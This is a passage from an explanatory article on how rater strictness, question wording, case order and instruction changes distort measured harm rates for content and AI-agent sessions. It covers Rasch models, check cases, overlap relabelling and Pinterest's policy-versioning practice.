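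Whether errors varied more between sentence pairs or between raters depended on how an error was defined. When Chew and colleagues counted every label that differed from the group's preferred one, errors varied more between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on a log-odds scale) than between raters (0.30). When they counted only labels that the same rater later rejected, nearly all the variation was between raters (1.19, against 0.05 between sentence pairs). A developer who assumes each case has one right answer would therefore rewrite the difficult cases, while one who accepts several readings would examine the raters.

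With only four raters, the estimates of how much raters differ are rough. The estimate of how much the circumstances of the moment affect labels is even weaker, because it compares two ways of scoring the same label for errors rather than labels given on two occasions.

The framework also has no term for the version of the instrument, and Chew and colleagues leave such effects to future work. Reiter and colleagues include such a term in their analysis of language models that labeled tweets. Across repeated runs of the same model and task design, the share of tweets labeled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. Changing the design added 5.6 points for offensive language and 5.7 for hate speech.

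### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Raters have different decision thresholds, which a statistical model can estimate for each person. The Measuring Hate Speech project did this with a Rasch model, a method best known from educational testing. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes how 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. They answered ten questions about each comment they rated, such as how insulting it was and whether it called for violence.

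The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose the higher of two neighboring answers, such as "strongly agree" over "agree":

*log(chance of the higher answer ÷ chance of the lower answer) = θ − δ − α − τ*

Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, and *δ* is how extreme the question is, since far more comments are insulting than genocidal. The rater's threshold is *α*, and *τ* reflects how rarely people choose the higher answer. All four are on the same scale, so a one-unit increase in the comment's hatefulness exactly offsets a one-unit increase in the rater's threshold. Sachdeva and colleagues call *α* "severity", which can be confusing because a rater with a high *α* is less likely to judge a comment hateful. The term makes more sense in exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks.

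Suppose that *θ* − *δ* − *τ* = 1 for some comment and question. A rater with an average threshold (*α* = 0) has a 73% chance of choosing the higher answer. A rater whose threshold is one unit lower has an 88% chance, and a rater whose threshold is one unit higher has a 50% chance.

The model can distinguish a strict rater from a hateful set of comments only if different people judge some of the same comments. Each person therefore rated 26 comments, including 6 from a shared set of 70 that ranged from supportive to genocidal. The median rater took 49 minutes, for which the project paid $7.

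A developer could use the same method when new raters replace old ones. If both groups judge some of the same sessions, the model can show whether a higher harm rate comes from stricter raters or worse conduct by the agent. But if the new raters also receive new instructions, the model's estimate of their strictness will include the effect of the instructions. To separate the two, the developer would have to add a term for the instruction version and assign versions at random.

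The basic model also assumes that a rater is equally strict about every case. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found in the same data that people were more likely to see hate in comments about their own racial group, a pattern that a single threshold per rater cannot represent. The project also excluded about a quarter of its raters, for reasons including rushing, erratic answers and extreme thresholds. Some of those with extreme thresholds may simply have held unusual opinions.

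### How large the measured shifts are

The table compares shifts from the main experiments. "Points" means percentage points unless the row names a rating scale.

| Experiment | What changed | What people or models judged | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugg | "Allow" or "forbid" | Whether to ban speeches against democracy | 16 points |
| O'Hara and colleagues | "Wrong" or "blameworthy" | Moral dilemmas and misdeeds | 0.36 on a 9-point scale |
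| Ross and colleagues | Definition shown or not | Whether Twitter should ban a tweet | 15 points |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Checklist or direct verdict | Violations of invented rules | Under 8 to 20 points |
| Laakasuo and colleagues | Human or robot doctor | Turning off life support | 0.76 on a 7-point scale |
| Schwarz and colleagues | Scale from 0 to 10 or −5 to +5 | Share rating their own success in the bottom six steps | 21 points |
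| Cruz and colleagues | Positive or negative statement | Belief in political claims | 4.9 to 14.7 points |
| Kern and colleagues | Five screen layouts | Hate speech in tweets | 6.7 points |
| Eckman and colleagues | Milder or worse tweets beforehand | Moderately hateful tweets | 18 points |
| Zhang | Twelve instructions for an automated judge | Responses from DeepSeek V3 | 24.2 points |
| Weng and colleagues | Equivalent rewordings of a policy for automated judges | Records of agents' actions | Up to 7.6 points of extra changed verdicts |

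These figures are on different scales, so their order is weak evidence of which effects matter most. Two are shifts in average ratings, which change a harm rate only where ratings are close to the threshold, and several come from unusually disputed cases. Weng and colleagues counted every changed verdict, whereas a shift in a rate leaves out changes that cancel each other.

The gap between the highest and lowest rates tends to grow as researchers try more versions, so twelve instructions will usually produce a wider range than five layouts. The standard deviation between versions is a fairer comparison. It is 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3, the most sensitive of the six models Zhang tested. Reiter and colleagues calculated 2.7 points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language across the five layouts used with people. The corresponding figures were 5.1 and 4.6 points for language models that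 labeled the same tweets without stating their confidence.

The figures for people include chance differences between the groups of raters, so the layouts themselves probably contributed a little less. The figures are also imprecise because there were only five layouts. For offensive language, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 2 to 10 points.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Some safeguards make labels depend less on the instrument. Others only show the developer that a problem exists, which is useful if the developer acts on it.

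| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial interviews | Raters misread the question | Reveals | Skilled interviewers' time |
| Direct questions | People agree with any statement | Reduces | Labels no longer match older ones |
| Random order for each rater | Neighboring cases and position affect labels | Reduces | Almost none |
| Hidden repeats | Raters are inconsistent or their standards drift | Reveals | Extra labels |
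| Fixed check cases | Standards drift as the mix of cases changes | Reveals, may also reduce | Extra labels and cases with settled answers |
| Feedback | Raters misunderstand the rules | Reduces, but can shift thresholds | Settled answers |
| Several wordings | The harm rate depends on one wording | Reveals and reduces | Writing and checking the wordings |
| Published instructions | Readers can't tell why two studies differ | Reveals | Developers could tune models to the wording |

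In a trial interview, a rater labels a few cases while explaining aloud what the question means to them. Such interviews could have revealed that some raters in the DICES dataset judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one person with a misreading that affects 20% of raters, but only an 18% chance if it affects 2%. Chew and colleagues recommend similar steps, such as trying out ambiguous cases in advance and collecting written reasons, but did not test whether these steps improve labels.

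The evidence is stronger for direct questions, which usually did better than agree/disagree statements in experiments in the European Social Survey. However, those experiments did not involve harm labels.

When each rater sees the cases in a different random order, a given case follows different cases for different raters. Each case can still influence how a rater judges the next, but these influences tend to cancel out when the developer combines the raters' labels. In the translation experiment, where everyone saw the same order, averaging removed only part of the effect. Random order can't correct a shift caused by the overall mix of cases.

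#### Repeats and check cases

Hidden repeats show whether a rater's standard has changed during the work. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used them in a study of whether readers find a common phrase in research papers annoying. For each rater and batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, mixed with the remaining items. In a later set, one rater gave all ten hidden repeats the same labels as before. This is only weak evidence of a stable standard, since a rater who changes up to about 30% of labels could plausibly do the same.

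The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose a rater relabels 40 old sessions, changing eight labels from "safe" to "harmful" and two from "harmful" to "safe". The share labeled harmful has risen by 15 percentage points, which suggests that the rater's standard has become stricter. But if changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so a developer would need to combine repeats from several raters to be confident. Equal numbers of changes in both directions would suggest inconsistency without drift.

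Check cases are sessions with settled labels that the developer mixes into every batch and leaves out when calculating the harm rate. If raters start labeling the check cases differently, their standard has probably moved. The cases might also help keep the standard steady, since the students on the ethics board did not shift their standard when their mix of proposals stayed the same. But that experiment did not test adding check cases to a changing mix.

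Adding check cases at a constant rate would keep the mix only partly steady. In the earlier example, an agent's successor reduces clearly harmful sessions from 120 to 48 in every 1,000, so the share that raters see falls from 12% to 4.8%. If the developer adds 100 check sessions to both batches, half of them clearly harmful, the share still falls from 15.5% to 8.9%. To hold the share at 12%, the developer could instead add 82 clearly harmful sessions to the second batch only. Raters may begin to recognize check cases that return too often, so the developer needs a large pool of them.

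Feedback that tells raters the settled answers can correct misunderstandings, but it can also make raters stricter when targets become rare, as it did in the dot experiments. It also makes sense only when there is an official answer, because if the developer wants raters' own opinions, feedback teaches them to give someone else's.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend planning for these checks when designing a dataset, since each needs a different kind of data. A developer who collected only one label from each rater for each case, in one order and with one wording, can't run any of them afterwards.

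#### Several wordings and published instructions

Using several wordings shows how much the harm rate depends on each one, and averaging the results makes the rate depend less on any single wording. In the invented example at the start of this section, dividing the 200 raters among four versions would reduce the margin of error from about 10 points to about 5, without any extra labels. This assumes that the four versions are equally reasonable and have different flaws. Averaging won't correct a flaw they all share, such as leaving out the same kind of harm.

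Zhang suggests that benchmarks report the range of harm rates across wordings, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether this would make them more useful. Since a range tends to widen with the number of wordings, readers would also need to know how many the developer tried. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two task designs. Two designs can show that a harm rate depends on the design, but are too few to show how widely it could vary.

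Publishing the instrument lets other people repeat the measurement and find out why their results differ, though it doesn't make any label more accurate. Kern and colleagues suggest that poor documentation may explain why researchers had trouble recreating the well-known image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For an automated judge, Reiter and colleagues would publish the model and its version, the prompt, the task structure, the number of cases shown at once, any request for confidence scores, the temperature setting (which controls randomness) and the date. The equivalent for human raters would include pictures of every screen, the rules for ordering cases and the method for combining labels.

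### When the instructions change halfway through

Projects that run for years eventually have to revise their instructions. Suppose a developer measures a harm rate of 20% in June, revises the instructions in July and measures 24% in August. The agent may have become more harmful, or the new instructions may have led annotators to label more sessions as harmful.

To find out, the developer can draw 500 sessions from the two months, randomly assign raters to the old or new instructions, and have both groups label all 500. Here is an invented result:

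| | Harmful under the new instructions | Safe under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful under the old instructions | 90 | 10 |
| Safe under the old instructions | 40 | 360 |

The harm rate is 20% under the old instructions and 26% under the new ones, so the revision raises it by 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this shift is 3.3 to 8.7 points, and it would be wider after allowing for differences between the two groups of raters. If the shift applies to all the June sessions, their 20% harm rate corresponds to about 26% under the new instructions, and August's 24% would be a fall of 2 points. That fall is smaller than the uncertainty about the shift, so the developer can't tell whether the agent improved. The apparent 4-point increase from June to August may well have come from the instructions.

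The June sessions already have labels under the old instructions, but the developer still needs raters to label them again under those same instructions. If raters have become stricter since June, a developer who compared the June labels directly with labels under the new instructions would mistake that change for an effect of the revision. The developer can measure how far standards have drifted by comparing the fresh labels under the old instructions with the June labels, and can measure the effect of the revision by comparing them with the labels under the new instructions.

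A single correction of 6 points can also mislead if the revision affects some kinds of session more than others. Suppose 200 of the 500 sessions involved deletions, and the new instructions say more about deletions:

| Kind of session | Old instructions | New instructions | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions (200) | 40 harmful (20%) | 66 harmful (33%) | 13 points |
| Other (300) | 60 harmful (20%) | 64 harmful (21%) | 1.3 points |

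If deletions later fall from 40% to 20% of sessions, the overall shift will be about 3.7 points. The developer should therefore correct each kind of session separately. For the same reason, keeping the instructions unchanged doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Reiter and colleagues point out that a fixed instrument keeps comparisons between groups or periods fair only if it affects them all equally.

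Whether to join the old and new harm rates in one series depends mainly on what the revision changed. If the revision clarified the same idea of harm, the developer can reasonably convert the old rates, provided the shift is similar within each kind of session and the overlap sample is large enough. In this example, the sample of 500 is too small to detect a change of 2 points. A sample of 2,000 would roughly halve the margin of error for the shift, to about 1.4 points.

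If the revision changed what counts as harm, converting the old rates is harder to justify. Suppose the old instructions counted only damage, while the new ones also count forbidden actions that did no damage. The overlap sample would show how often the two sets of labels differ, but the conversion could become inaccurate if an agent later did less damage while taking more forbidden actions. The developer should then mark a break in the series or relabel the old sessions under the new instructions. Relabeling takes more work and requires the full records, but it applies the same definition of harm to the whole series.

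### How Pinterest handles policy changes

The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a similar overlap when it changes its content rules. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set of content that trained specialists have labeled. Pinterest gives each policy and each release of the reference set a version that it never edits, so anyone can later check which rules a label followed.

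When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing reference set under the new rules. Before Pinterest changes how it enforces the policy, comparing the old and new labels shows how many items move from acceptable to violating and vice versa. Pinterest then scores its human reviewers and language models against the new labels only.

The approach has clear advantages over announcing new rules and watching the numbers. But the comparison may reflect more than the effect of the policy, since the old labels were made earlier and specialists can change their minds. Tian and colleagues don't describe having anyone relabel the items under the old policy at the same time, which would separate the policy's effect from changes of mind, and they don't report the size of any shift.

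Pinterest also can't use the reference set to directly measure how a policy changes the rate of violations on the platform, because it deliberately fills the set with rare content and difficult cases. The set for adult content also balances violating and acceptable items. If 10% of the set's labels change, the share for ordinary content could be far smaller. To estimate that share, Pinterest would have to weight the items by how common they are or relabel a random sample.

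The overall score against the new labels could miss some reviewers who have become worse at applying rules that didn't change, although Tian and colleagues argue that it is enough to detect them. A reviewer who learns the new rules well but forgets some of the old ones might keep the same overall score. Scoring the items whose labels changed separately from those whose labels stayed the same would reveal this.

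Pinterest also reruns the same language model, with the same prompt, on an old version of the reference set. Because the content and instructions are identical, different results point to a technical fault or an unannounced change in the system. A developer could use this test to check whether an automated judge of agents still behaves as it did last year.

Reference labels can also help to compare two automated judges. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use a standard correction from medical screening, where *r* is the judge's hit rate and *f* is its false-alarm rate:

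*corrected rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)*

Suppose a developer replaces its judge, and the measured harm rate rises from 8% to 12%. The old judge catches 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, so the corrected rate is 7.7%. The new judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%, so the corrected rate is 8.2%. Nearly all of the apparent increase comes from the change of judge.

The formula assumes that the error rates hold for the cases in question, so Dobi and colleagues estimate them from a random subset of the sample they use to measure violations. Wrongly flagged items matter most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half the items it flags are acceptable. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate but applies the formula when the share of wrongly flagged items reaches about a tenth of the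 measured rate.

This correction can't make rates from before and after a rule change comparable, because the reference labels also follow different rules in the two periods. To keep rates comparable, Pinterest periodically relabels older content. It can afford this partly because its language models cost about 95% less per thousand labels than human reviewers.
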